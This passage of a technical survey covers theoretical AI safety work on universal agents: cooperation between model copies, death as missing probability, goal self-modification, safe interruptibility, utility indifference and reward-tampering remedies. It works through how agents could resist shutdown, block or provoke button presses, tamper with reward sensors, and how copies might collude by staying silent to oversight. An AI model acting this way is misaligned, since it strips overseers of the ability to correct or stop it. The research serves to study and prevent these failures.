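The two rules disagree most clearly when an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma once against a copy of itself. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

Let $p$ be the probability that the other player does whatever the agent does. For an evidential agent, cooperating is worth $3p$, and defecting is worth $p+5(1-p)=5-4p$. Cooperation is better when

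$$3p>5-4p,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\tfrac57\approx0.71.$$

The agent doesn't need to be certain that it faces a copy. If it thinks the other player is either a copy or someone who tosses a coin, it cooperates once the probability of a copy exceeds 3/7, because a coin-tosser also matches its move half the time. In the table, the probability of a copy is 0.6, and the agent starts out thinking that a copy is equally likely to cooperate or defect.

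| | Evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the other cooperates if the agent cooperates | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Chance the other cooperates if the agent defects | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Value of cooperating | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Value of defecting | 1.8 | 3.0 |

A causal agent defects no matter what probability $q$ it assigns to the other player cooperating, because defecting has an expected value of $1+4q$ and cooperating only $3q$. Defenders of the causal rule point out that the other player's move doesn't depend causally on the agent's, so defecting brings more money whatever the other player does. Defenders of the evidential rule reply that two copies of a causal agent get 1 each, while two copies of an evidential agent get 3 each. The two sides disagree about whether an agent may treat its own decision as evidence when it decides. The mathematics of embedded agents can express either answer.

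Evidential cooperation would also matter for oversight. Cohen expected a strong agent to win over the AI systems meant to restrain it by promising them reward. Copies of one model that reason evidentially might cooperate without a promise or a message. If people rewarded each copy for reporting the other's misconduct, the copies would face a prisoner's dilemma, and both might stay silent.

#### How copies could discover each other

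Agents usually start without proof that they face a copy. Meulemans and colleagues work through a case where two identical agents have to infer it. The agents repeat the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and each cares only about the current round. Each assigns probability $\alpha$ to the other being an exact copy, and otherwise expects the other's strategy to be drawn independently from the same prior. With these payoffs, cooperation is the better choice once the probability of a copy exceeds one half.

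Let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a randomly drawn strategy defects for $k$ rounds against a defector. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, the probability that the other is a copy is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m_k}.$$

Suppose $\alpha=0.1$ and $m_k$ halves in each of the first few rounds. The probability of a copy is 0.1 at the start, 0.47 after three rounds and 0.64 after four. The agents defect in the first four rounds and then, because their moves have always matched, cooperate in every later round.

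A lower $\alpha$ can prevent this. If 5 per cent of the prior's weight is on strategies that never stop defecting against a defector, $m_k$ never falls below 0.05. If $\alpha$ is also at most 1/21, the probability of a copy never exceeds one half, and the agents defect for ever. Whether two identical agents end in lasting cooperation or lasting conflict can therefore depend on the $\alpha$ their designers chose.

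### Embedded equilibria

Mutual cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma is not a Nash equilibrium, because each player could gain by defecting if the other's strategy stayed fixed. Meulemans and colleagues instead use an embedded equilibrium, in which all players share a description of how their policies depend on one another, and each uses it to work out what the others would do if it acted differently. Mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium if the two players always act alike under the shared description. An embedded equilibrium is the same as a Nash equilibrium if the description treats the players as independent.

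They also define a subjective embedded equilibrium, where each player acts optimally given its own beliefs and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. They prove that embedded agents with a grain of truth approach this equilibrium in repeated games. If all the agents share the same mixture over universes, they also approach an embedded equilibrium.

These results are much weaker outside repeated games with known payoffs. An ordinary dualistic agent can also learn to cooperate with its twin if its prior includes an environment that copies its moves. It would behave the same as an embedded agent, but it would cooperate because it wrongly believes that its action causes its twin's. Meulemans and colleagues accept that the subjective equilibria of embedded and dualistic agents are mathematically equivalent in this general setting. They claim that the embedded agent has the advantage of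 a true belief, which Occam's razor naturally justifies.

They also prove that in the general setting, suitable dogmatic beliefs can make any set of deterministic policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. Convergence to such an equilibrium is therefore not evidence that the agents act sensibly.

Meulemans and colleagues give embedded agents a grain of truth by using either reflective oracles or a new construction, the reflective universal inductor. The inductor's oracle answers queries about a single universal mixture of programs that can themselves query the oracle. The inductor doesn't redistribute the probability of programs that stop producing output, so it is closer than reflective oracles to Solomonoff's original method. However, all agents must share one prior, and each can query the oracle only a limited number of times per action, which rules out planning over an infinite future.

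### What still lies outside

These theories make the most progress on one of Demski and Garrabrant's four problems, how an agent can model a world that contains its equals. They also make some progress on choice. Meulemans and colleagues require every action to keep some positive probability in the agent's beliefs, a condition they call a grain of uncertainty, which avoids dividing zero by zero. The agent can then work out what to expect from an action it never takes, but that expectation may come almost entirely from its prior. An agent could still leave the $10 bill on the table for ever because it expects something terrible to happen if it reaches for the money.

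Predicting its own actions doesn't automatically protect an agent from damage either. The fully optimal embedded agent uses its mixture to predict percepts but ignores the mixture's predictions of the agent's future actions, and plans as though it will choose every later action itself. It would therefore overvalue the button that scrambles its later choices, just as AIXI does. Meulemans and colleagues also describe an agent that plans one step ahead and relies on its self-model after that. This agent would value the button correctly if its self-model included the damage. But in one of their main convergence results for such planners, the planning horizon grows without limit, and the further ahead an agent plans, the less it uses its self-model.

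Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism (2021) departs further from AIXI. Its hypotheses describe the physical world together with the results of computations, and the agent's goals concern which computations the world is running, so the agent doesn't need a privileged place at one end of an interface. "Infra-Bayesian" refers to the use of sets of probability distributions, which the agent judges by their worst case. Using sets lets a hypothesis describe part of the world and leave the rest open, which suits an agent much smaller than its surroundings. Wyeth and Hutter set the theory aside as a more extreme departure than the modified versions of AIXI they study.

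The largest gap in the oracle-based theories is that they do not model bounded computation. A reflective oracle is outside the world, so nothing in the world can damage it, and the agents that consult it have unlimited time to compute between actions. An embedded agent such as Demski and Garrabrant's Emmy has to decide what to think about and when to stop. Limit computability helps little with this, because it guarantees that the approximations will eventually be right but gives no bound on how long that takes.

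Assuming unlimited computation also hides the problem of self-improvement. An agent that can compute everything it needs has no use for a faster processor, and it never has to trust a successor that can reason further than it can. Demski and Garrabrant's problem of subsystems doesn't arise in these models, since an agent defined only by its policy has no parts that could pursue goals of their own.

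## Would a universal agent preserve itself, rewrite itself or resist being stopped?

AIXI's equation has no term for survival or an off switch. How AIXI would treat them depends on details that theorists usually settle by convention, such as whether rewards range from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 0.

### Death as missing probability

The universal prior's probabilities for the next percept can sum to less than one, because some programs fall silent. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret this semimeasure loss as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. A policy needs a percept before it can choose its next action, so an agent that receives no percept never acts again. After history $h$ and action $a$, the chance of death in environment $\mu$ is

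$$L_\mu(ha)=1-\sum_{e}\mu(e\mid ha).$$

Meulemans and colleagues treat the gap similarly, by giving the missing probability to an extra symbol that marks the end of the sequence.

Martin and colleagues prove that, for an agent that maximises value, dying in this sense is equivalent to entering a state that it can never leave and where every reward is 0. This zero follows from the value formula, which adds up only the rewards the agent receives, so nobody has to write it into the model.

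Subtracting 1 from every reward normally leaves an agent's choices unchanged. But when semimeasure loss is treated as the chance of death, the agent receives this penalty only while it is alive, so the subtraction can change whether it prefers to live. Suppose it earns 0.5 per step, with a discount factor of 0.9. Living forever is then worth 5 and death is worth 0, so the agent prefers to live. After the subtraction it earns −0.5 per step, which makes living forever worth −5, while death is still worth 0, so it prefers to die.

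| | Reward of 0.5 per step | After subtracting 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay where it is safe | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Stay where each step carries a 10% chance of death | 0.24 | −0.24 |
| Die at once | 0 | 0 |

The shift reverses the agent's preferences. Martin and colleagues prove that if rewards are never negative, an agent that knows its environment avoids any action certain to kill it immediately, as long as some other action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, the agent takes an immediately fatal action whenever one is available. Designers can prevent the reversal by modelling death as an explicit state and shifting its reward along with the others. Death then gives −1 per step, so staying safe is again the best choice.

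### What survivors conclude

AIXI also has to estimate how dangerous its environment is, and it can do so only while alive. Martin and colleagues compare a risky environment with a rescaled version that never kills the agent but is otherwise the same. Each time the agent survives a step that could have killed it, the safe version gains weight relative to the risky one. If AIXI keeps surviving, its estimate of the chance of dying at the next step tends to zero, however dangerous the environment is.

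For example, suppose an agent starts out giving odds of 9 to 1 that each step carries a 10 per cent risk of death rather than none. Each step it survives multiplies those odds by 0.9. After 21 steps it thinks safety is more likely, and after 50 it gives the risky hypothesis a probability of about 4 per cent.

This reasoning is sound if the prior is right. Out of 1,000 such agents, 900 would start in risky worlds, and about 5 of those would survive 50 steps. All 100 agents in safe worlds would also survive, so a survivor is probably in a safe world. But the 5 or so survivors in risky worlds are just as confident as the others, and will keep taking the same risk.

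AIXI learns only about the risks it takes. If it can either do something harmless or jump off a cliff, it may never jump, and so never get evidence about whether jumping would kill it. Martin and colleagues conclude that AIXI can become certain that it will live forever without becoming certain that no action could kill it.

### Silence as ignorance

When a program stops printing, it makes no further predictions, so the probabilities of the possible next observations can add up to less than one. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) know of no strong argument that this missing probability tends to match the agent's chance of death. They propose treating it as ignorance about what comes next.

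In the earlier example of semimeasure loss, the next symbol was a 1 with probability 1/2 and a 0 with probability 1/4, which left 1/4 missing. If the missing part represents ignorance, the probability of a 1 could be anything from 1/2 to 3/4. In the theory of imprecise probability, the set of all distributions within such limits is called a credal set. Wyeth and Hutter evaluate a policy by its worst expected result over this set, which they compute with the Choquet integral, a kind of average that still works when probabilities don't add up to 1.

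If the symbol is also the reward, the possible treatments of the missing quarter give these values:

| | Rewards of 0 and 1 | After subtracting 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, counted as 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Ignorance, worst case | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Solomonoff's rescaling | 0.67 | −0.33 |

The shift lowers the value under the death interpretation by only 0.75, which is why shifting rewards can change the agent's behaviour. It lowers the worst-case value by exactly 1 for every policy, so an agent that assumes the worst makes the same choices regardless of where zero lies on the reward scale.

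Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two interpretations give the same value when rewards are non-negative and can be 0, because the worst that can follow silence is then a reward of 0 at every later step. The values can differ when 0 is not a possible reward. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, one action safely gives a reward of 1. The other gives 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The discounts are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1 under both interpretations. If silence means death, always choosing the perilous action is worth 2/3, so the agent chooses the safe one. If silence means ignorance, the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 at every later step, because the environment has no lower reward. Always choosing the perilous action is then worth 4/3, so the agent chooses it. An agent that assumes the worst may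 therefore risk real death, because its worst case includes only the percepts that its designers listed.

For a broad class of non-negative goals, a computer can approximate the worst-case value steadily from below, but it generally can't do this for the death-based value once rewards are negative. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this technical advantage doesn't directly make AIXI easier to approximate, and that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism.

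It is also unclear whether switching off a real machine would count as silence under either interpretation. If people turn an agent off overnight, its next percept arrives in the morning and its history has no gap.

### Rewriting the goal

An agent that can edit its own code could keep running and still lose its goal. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any intelligent system would protect its goal, because the goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions pursue it too. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues worked out when this argument holds.

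In their model, each action consists of something the agent does in the world and a choice of the policy or goal it will have at the next step. A goal is a utility function, $u_t$, which scores each history between 0 and 1. They assume the agent can make any such change at any time. This overestimates the agent's power, so a proof that it won't misuse that power also covers weaker agents.

One example is a chess program that plays through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. A bug lets it enter a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose it now averages 0.7 per step, and after the change it would play carelessly and average 0.1 by its original utility function. Whether it enters the command depends on how it calculates the value of the change.

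| Value function | Goal used to score the future | Policy expected to choose later moves | Keep the goal | Rewrite it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The new one | Present or rewritten | 0.7 | 1 |
| Ignorant | The current one | Present | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Realistic | The current one | Rewritten | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal, and Everitt and colleagues prove that no policy is better than this one by the agent's own calculation. At worst, it may then care only about surviving to keep its perfect score, much like Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker with its delusion box. The ignorant agent is indifferent to modifying itself because it doesn't see that the change will affect its later actions, so it may damage itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues say that agents built on a dualistic view of the world are typically ignorant, which fits AIXI's anvil problem.

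Only the realistic agent reliably keeps its goal. Its value function is

$$Q^{\mathrm{re}}_t(ha_t)=\mathbb{E}\left[u_t+\gamma\,V^{\mathrm{re},\,\pi_{t+1}}_t\right],$$

where $\pi_{t+1}$ is the policy that the action installs. The agent foresees what its successor would do, but judges it by the goal it has now. Everitt and colleagues prove that if the first policy is optimal in this sense, every policy that the agent later switches to will also act optimally by the original goal.

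An earlier proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) covered an agent that changes itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues show that even an agent that breaks ties arbitrarily makes only harmless changes. Designers therefore don't have to penalise self-modification. Such a penalty could discourage useful changes, such as switching to a faster version of the same program.

The theorem covers only situations that the agent reaches, so a successor may have bad plans for situations that should never arise. It also assumes that the agent already knows what each modification would do. Its guarantee extends only to the utility function, so a realistic chess program might still tamper with the board program that reports its wins.

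Protecting the original goal can cause harm. If the designers made a mistake in the goal, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to fix it. If they planned for the goal to change as the agent learned more about what people value, the agent will have an incentive to rewrite itself to stop learning. It may also remove the random exploration they added to correct a bad prior, because exploring usually lowers expected utility.

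### Interruptions that teach nothing

Designers may want to stop an agent while it is still learning, without teaching it to avoid being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for bringing in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person has to shut it down and carry it in, and it gets 0. Going out for boxes therefore averages 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although nobody meant to change its task.

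Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy, not as an event in the environment. If $I(h)$ is the probability that the situation calls for an interruption, the agent's actual behaviour is

$$\theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}+\bigl(1-\theta_t I(h)\bigr)\,\pi,$$

where $\pi$ is its own policy and $\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}$ is what it does when interrupted, such as standing still. The factor $\theta_t$ starts below 1, because an agent that people always interrupted in some situation could never learn about it. It rises towards 1 over time.

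An agent is safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it learns to act as well as the best policy would if there were no further interruptions. This property has strong and weak versions, as asymptotic optimality does. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, says more simply that interrupting an agent must not teach it to avoid future interruptions.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm for MDPs, already has this property. It keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the value of each action $a$ in each state $s$. After taking an action, receiving a reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, it moves its estimate towards

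$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

The maximum refers to the best next action, whatever the agent actually does next. Algorithms that can learn about one policy while following another in this way are called off-policy. Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, is on-policy. It replaces the maximum with $Q(s',a_{t+1})$, where $a_{t+1}$ is the action the agent actually takes next, even if a person forced that action.

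Suppose that once the robot is outside, its best action is worth 10 and being carried in is worth 0. Staying indoors is worth 6, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and going out gives no immediate reward. Q-learning values going out at 0.9 × 10 = 9 however often it rains, so the robot goes out. Sarsa averages the two outcomes and gets 4.5, so the robot stays in. Orseau and Armstrong make Sarsa safe by updating it with an action drawn from its own uninterrupted policy. Their proofs assume a finite MDP in which the agent can get from any state to any other and keeps trying every action.

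Orseau and Armstrong also prove a result for general environments. Lattimore and Hutter's agent, which explores in random bursts, can be made weakly safely interruptible in every deterministic computable environment if it explores more often than in the original design. In that case, $\theta_t$ can be $1-1/\log(t+1)$. After a million steps, the agent would still ignore an interruption signal about 7 per cent of the time at each step. That would make a poor emergency stop, though repeating the signal at a second step would cut the chance that the agent ignores both to about 0.5 per cent. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether $\theta_t$ could rise faster.

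Other learners respond differently to interruption. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) extends the analysis to cases in which the executed action differs from the one the agent chose. A method that searches for the policy with the highest total reward takes these changes into account, while Q-learning ignores them. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a version of Sarsa that ignores how an interruption affects its current action but considers how it affects later ones, and tries to disable the off switch. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) studies how interruptions may change the joint policy that several learners arrive at.

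### An agent that can see the button coming

Q-learning is safely interruptible because its update rule assumes that it will always take the best action next. *Utility indifference*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, calls this a kind of blindness and doubts that generally intelligent systems would share it. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the Q-learner is ignorant about interruptions. It doesn't resist them because it can't represent them, and the same limitation can lead an agent to overlook forced changes to its actions that are damaging.

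Orseau and Armstrong's counterexample shows that an agent that isn't blind to interruptions can avoid them. With a discount of 0.5, a policy that gets a reward of 1 at every step is worth 2. If the agent is interrupted with a probability of at least one half in one of the states this policy visits, the policy is worth at most 1.75. Another policy gets only 0.9 per step but never enters that state, so it is worth 1.8. An agent that knows about the interruptions therefore chooses the second policy and is never stopped.

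Whether AIXI would resist being stopped depends on how one defines it. Orseau and Armstrong don't consider it a good candidate for an interruptible agent, because it may stop exploring too soon even if no one interrupts it. Arbital nevertheless counts it as interruptible, since AIXI plans as if it will carry out its best actions later. Wyeth's redefinition of AIXI, meant to help it learn about its own processor, would remove this protection. The redefined agent treats interference with its actions as a feature of the world, so it could learn to predict interruptions and avoid those that would reduce its reward.

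Self-modification makes the problem worse because the interruption rule is part of the agent's own program. A realistic agent that could edit its program would delete the rule if following it lowered expected utility. Orseau and Armstrong's model doesn't let the agent edit its program.

Blindness to interruptions is also a problem when people want the agent to prepare for them. If they shut it down at 2 a.m. every night, it should finish or secure its work beforehand, but it can't if it acts as though no one will ever interrupt it again. Orseau and Armstrong think scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

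### Making the agent indifferent

Indifference methods let the agent foresee that the button may be pressed, but aim to give it no reason to care. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person guarding an AI, ready to detonate explosives that would destroy it. An AI that wanted to misbehave would first try to take control of the explosives. If it valued being blown up as much as succeeding, it would have no reason to do so, and the explosives would probably still work.

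Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues study a simple version of this problem in *Corrigibility* (2015), using an agent with a shutdown button. They want the agent to shut down when someone presses the button, and neither to prevent nor to cause the press. It should also build the same obedience into any agents it creates, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. They consider penalties for resistance inadequate, because the agent would still have a reason to look for forms of resistance that the penalties don't cover.

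Suppose that normal operation is worth 10 to the agent, and that people will press the button with probability 0.5. The agent can lower this probability to 0.1 by blocking the button or raise it to 0.9 by provoking people. Either action reduces the value of normal operation from 10 to 9.

| | Shutdown worth 2 | Shutdown worth 20 | With indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 6 | 15 | 10 |
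| Block it | 8.3 | 10.1 | 9 |
| Provoke people to press it | 2.7 | 18.9 | 9 |

The agent blocks the button if shutdown is worth too little to it, and provokes people to press the button if shutdown is worth too much. Setting the value of shutdown at exactly 10 would work here, but designers usually can't know the right number in advance, and that number changes whenever the agent's prospects change.

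Some researchers would deliberately make shutdown attractive to an agent. Martin and colleagues suggest that an agent with negative rewards could act as a tripwire, destroying itself once it became capable enough to do so. They admit that such an agent would also be dangerous and would need a safe way to destroy itself. In *Shutdown seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) also defends tripwires, arguing that an AI with access to its own off switch would press it. The main objection is that an AI without access might do harm until people pressed the switch, but Goldstein considers this problem less serious than it looks.

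Indifference adjusts the value of shutdown automatically. Let $U_N$ be the normal utility, $U_S$ a utility that rewards shutting down properly, and $a$ the agent's action before anyone decides whether to press the button. If someone does press it, the agent gets $U_S+f(a)$, where

$$f(a)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{no press},a]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid\text{press},a].$$

After any action, the agent now expects the same utility whether or not people press the button. It won't give up any utility to change the probability of a press, and it shuts down once the button is pressed. Unlike safe interruptibility, this method works for an agent that knows exactly what the button does.

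The correction also removes any reason to keep the button working. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery, and leaving out the code that stops the machines would raise its normal utility by 0.01. If people press the button, the runaway machines will reduce its shutdown utility by 1,000. But $f$ rises to compensate for this loss, so the agent leaves out the code. Soares and colleagues think this will be hard to fix, because the compensation is central to how indifference works.

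The agent can also use the button to "manage the news". In one example, a coin toss gives the agent a normal utility of 10 for heads and 0 for tails, so just watching the toss is worth 5. But the agent could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. If nobody presses the button, the coin must have landed heads, so the expected normal utility given no press is 10. The correction gives the agent the same value if the arm presses the button, so building the arm is worth 10. An agent that couldn't reach the button might commit itself to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that people would press the button.

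Other versions have similar faults. Arbital describes one in which the agent plans as though the button had a fixed 25 per cent chance of being pressed. It could then buy a lottery ticket, commit itself to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and act as if it had a 75 per cent chance of winning. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered requiring the assumed probability to match the one that the chosen action produces, but in some cases no action meets this requirement. They also proposed a version based on causal reasoning, but its consequences were still unclear when the Arbital article was written.

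Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, distinguish events that an agent can influence from "unriggable" ones, whose probability is the same whatever it does. In their example, a robot is meant to give wristbands to adults at a concert, and later gets a reward for serving drinks to people who wear them. A person checks 1 per cent of customers and penalises the robot for mistakes. Judging customers by how old they look earns the robot about 0.50 per customer, but giving everyone a wristband earns 0.99. One remedy is to count the reward only for customers who are checked. Because the robot can't influence who is checked, it then behaves as though a check were certain, and gives wristbands and drinks only to customers it believes are adults.

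This avoids the problem of managing the news, but a shutdown button is rarely unriggable, because people decide whether to press it partly by watching the agent. Armstrong and O'Rourke instead use a correction like $f$ for a planned change from one reward to another at a fixed time. They prove that the agent acts optimally for the old reward before the change and for the new one afterwards. But they note that the arrangement is unstable, because the agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting the correction. They suggest weighting the correction slightly to give the agent a small reason to keep it.

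Their proofs also assume that the agent knows the true model of its world. If its model is wrong, designers have to calculate the corrections from that model rather than the true one, so they would need to know what the agent believes.

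## Can a different goal remove the incentive to tamper with reward?

Indifference methods leave an agent's goal in place and add corrections to it. Other researchers have tried to change what the agent maximises, or how far ahead it looks, so that it would gain nothing by tampering with its reward. Most of their designs otherwise resemble AIXI, with Bayesian learning over a very broad set of hypotheses and planning without limits on computation.

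*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes tampering with the reward function, the program that turns information about the world into a number, from tampering with the information this program receives. An agent tampers with the function if it forges a software update from its manufacturer so that every situation earns the maximum reward. A self-driving car that exploits a GPS bug to appear to be at its destination tampers only with the inputs. A design that prevents one kind of tampering may not prevent the other.

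### Utility computed from a world model

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard proposes changing the inputs to the utility function so that an agent evaluates its model of the environment. He gives the example of his own dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he infers that they are resting in the kitchen and concludes that they are reasonably happy. He is evaluating his mental model of the dogs, and a delusion that cut him off from them would make that model less accurate.

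Hibbard's agent first learns a model $q$ of its environment from its actions and observations. The model has internal states $z$ that the agent can't observe directly, and the utility of a history $h$ is an average over them:

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z).$$

In one of his two worked examples, the agent watches a switch that keeps its position for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent scores 1 each time it correctly predicts the switch's next position. It can also overwrite its view of the switch, which works as a delusion box. If it leaves the view alone, it is certain of the position on three steps out of four and guesses on the fourth, so it averages 0.875. If it keeps overwriting the view, it can only guess, and averages 0.5. The agent can predict this loss from its own model, so it doesn't use the box.

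Hibbard offers these examples but no general proof. The argument depends on the agent needing new observations. In a deterministic world, an agent that has learned an accurate model can predict everything without observing, so it loses nothing by blinding itself.

The designers also have to write the goal before the agent has learned the model that the goal refers to. Hibbard has them supply a specification, such as a description of John Smith and his health, which the agent matches to some structure in its model. The match may fail. In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) accepts that the agent needs an accurate model, but points out that a bad model causes simpler disasters. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves. This answers the worry about crude errors, but it doesn't help if the model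 predicts everything correctly and the agent matches the specification to the wrong part of it.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, show that defining an agent's utility over states of the world isn't enough to remove the incentive to tamper. The state of the world includes the state of the agent's sensors, so the utility function could be the number that the reward sensor reports. An agent with that utility function would tamper as readily as AIXI. The utility must therefore also ignore whatever the agent could do to its own sensors.

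### Reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter wanted to keep reward because it spares designers from writing out a utility function. Their agent treats each reward as evidence about an unknown utility function $u$. In their chess example, a judge looks at the board and sends the true utility of the position, but the agent receives that number through a sensor it can modify.

Treating reward as evidence doesn't remove the incentive by itself. Suppose the agent can either keep the game level or lose it. It thinks there is a 2/3 chance that losing is worth −1 and a 1/3 chance that it is worth 1. A level game is worth 0 either way. If the agent loses and sets its sensor to report 1, it concludes by Bayes' rule that losing must have been good, and it expects a value of 1. Everitt and Hutter prove that an unconstrained agent of this kind values actions exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser does.

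They add a constraint that compares two predictions. $B(r\mid s)$ is the probability that the agent will receive reward $r$ in state $s$, accounting for any change to its sensor. $C(r\mid s)$ is the total prior weight of the utility functions that assign $r$ to that state. The agent may take an action only if the two are equal for every reward in every state the action might lead to.

| | Predicted chance of a 1, $B$ | Prior weight of a 1, $C$ | Allowed? | Value |
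|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the game level | 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| Lose, leave the sensor alone | 1/3 | 1/3 | Yes | −1/3 |
| Lose, set the sensor to 1 | 1 | 1/3 | No | 1 |

The best remaining action is to keep the game level. Nobody had to tell the agent which actions count as tampering. The general proof takes one line. When $B$ and $C$ agree, $C$ can stand in for $B$, and the belief in $u$ that the agent can expect to hold after its reward arrives is

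$$\sum_r C(r\mid s)\,C(u\mid s,r)=C(u),$$

so no permitted action can be expected to shift the agent's beliefs about $u$ in a chosen direction. The value of an action becomes the average utility of its results under the agent's present beliefs, and reward drops out of the formula. The agent still learns. Deciding to look in the fridge shouldn't change how likely you think it is that there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should.

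In a toy test with 20 states, a reward maximiser always chose a state in which its sensor reported the maximum of 3. Under most settings, the constraint limited the other agent to states with an accurate sensor.

The theorem covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave open whether it extends to longer interactions. It also requires $B$ and $C$ to agree wherever the sensor is accurate. Everitt and Hutter suggest calibrating the two in a few situations that the designers know are free of tampering, which seems feasible for a small set of utility functions and much harder for a universal set. A broad prior could also include the utility function "whatever the sensor reports is good", which fits every reward the agent could receive. This is Cohen's proximal model again, and Everitt and Hutter can only hope that its weight is small.

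### Judging the future by today's reward function

An agent could instead pursue its current best guess about its goal at every step. Everitt and Hutter object that such an agent would try to stop learning so that its guess couldn't change. The 2021 paper on reward tampering shows that whether the agent would do this depends on how it plans.

Its main example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds towards a goal area. The designers want diamonds. By mistake, the reward function starts out rewarding rocks and penalising diamonds, but the user corrects it if the agent crosses the user's square. On two other squares, the agent can itself switch the reward for rocks or for diamonds between −1 and +1. An ordinary reward maximiser sets both to +1 and collects everything.

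Everitt and colleagues analyse the example with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose arrows show causal influence. Squares represent decisions, diamonds represent quantities the agent maximises, and circles represent everything else. An agent can have a reason to influence a variable only if that variable lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to a diamond. Let $A_t$ be the action at step $t$, $S_t$ the state, $\Theta_t$ the reward function in force and $R_t$ the reward. The ordinary agent's diagram contains the path $A_1\to\Theta_2\to R_2$, so the agent may be able to get more reward by changing the reward function.

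The remedy, which goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber, is for an agent planning at step $k$ to score every future state with its current reward function, using $R(S_t;\Theta_k)$ in place of $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$. This removes the direct incentive to tamper with the reward function. An indirect incentive may remain, because the agent's future reward function will determine its future actions.

| Agent | Path through the reward function | Possible incentive | What it does on the grid |
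|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximiser | $A_1\to\Theta_2\to R_2$ | Change the function | Makes both pay, collects both |
| Uses today's function, foresees later changes | $A_1\to\Theta_2\to A_2\to S_3\to R_3$ | Preserve the function | Avoids the user, collects rocks |
| Uses today's function, ignores later changes | None | None | Lets the user correct it, collects diamonds |

An agent that foresees changes to its reward function behaves like the realistic agents in the work on self-modification. An agent that ignores those changes plans as though it will always act on its current reward function, much as Q-learning ignores interruptions. It doesn't resist or seek correction, and it won't protect its reward function from accidents or hackers.

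The diagrams can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, and they rule it out only if the arrows the designers omitted are really absent. The result for the agent that ignores changes to its reward function assumes that the function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that it scores states of the world without regard to future reward functions. The first assumption can easily fail. If other agents can read the reward function, rewriting it might be a good way for the agent to convince them that it is a trustworthy partner.

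An agent can also plan for corrections without resisting them, if its actions can't bias what it learns about its goal. One such agent treats the user's feedback as evidence about a fixed but unknown reward function. Another works out which reward function the user would have arrived at if the agent had followed some harmless policy, and maximises that one. Both agents have a reason to learn about the goal sooner, and Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might forcefully interrogate its user to do so. Both may also ignore a genuine correction if it is uninformative under their model of the user.

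None of this protects the reward function's inputs. To protect them, Everitt and colleagues adapt Hibbard's idea and give the reward function the agent's beliefs instead of its raw observations. However, one world model might record 90 per cent confidence that a diamond is in place as (0.9, 0.1), and a later one might record the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), which an unchanged reward function would interpret as the opposite. An agent that plans with its present world model and ignores later changes to it has no incentive to exploit such a mismatch. The reward function still has to interpret the beliefs correctly, and nobody knows how to guarantee that for a large neural network. The analysis also does not address how to write a good reward function.

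### A sealed room and a short horizon

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) keeps reward as the goal and restricts what could affect it. Its agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), first appeared in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types back a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door opens, and BoMAI gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step.

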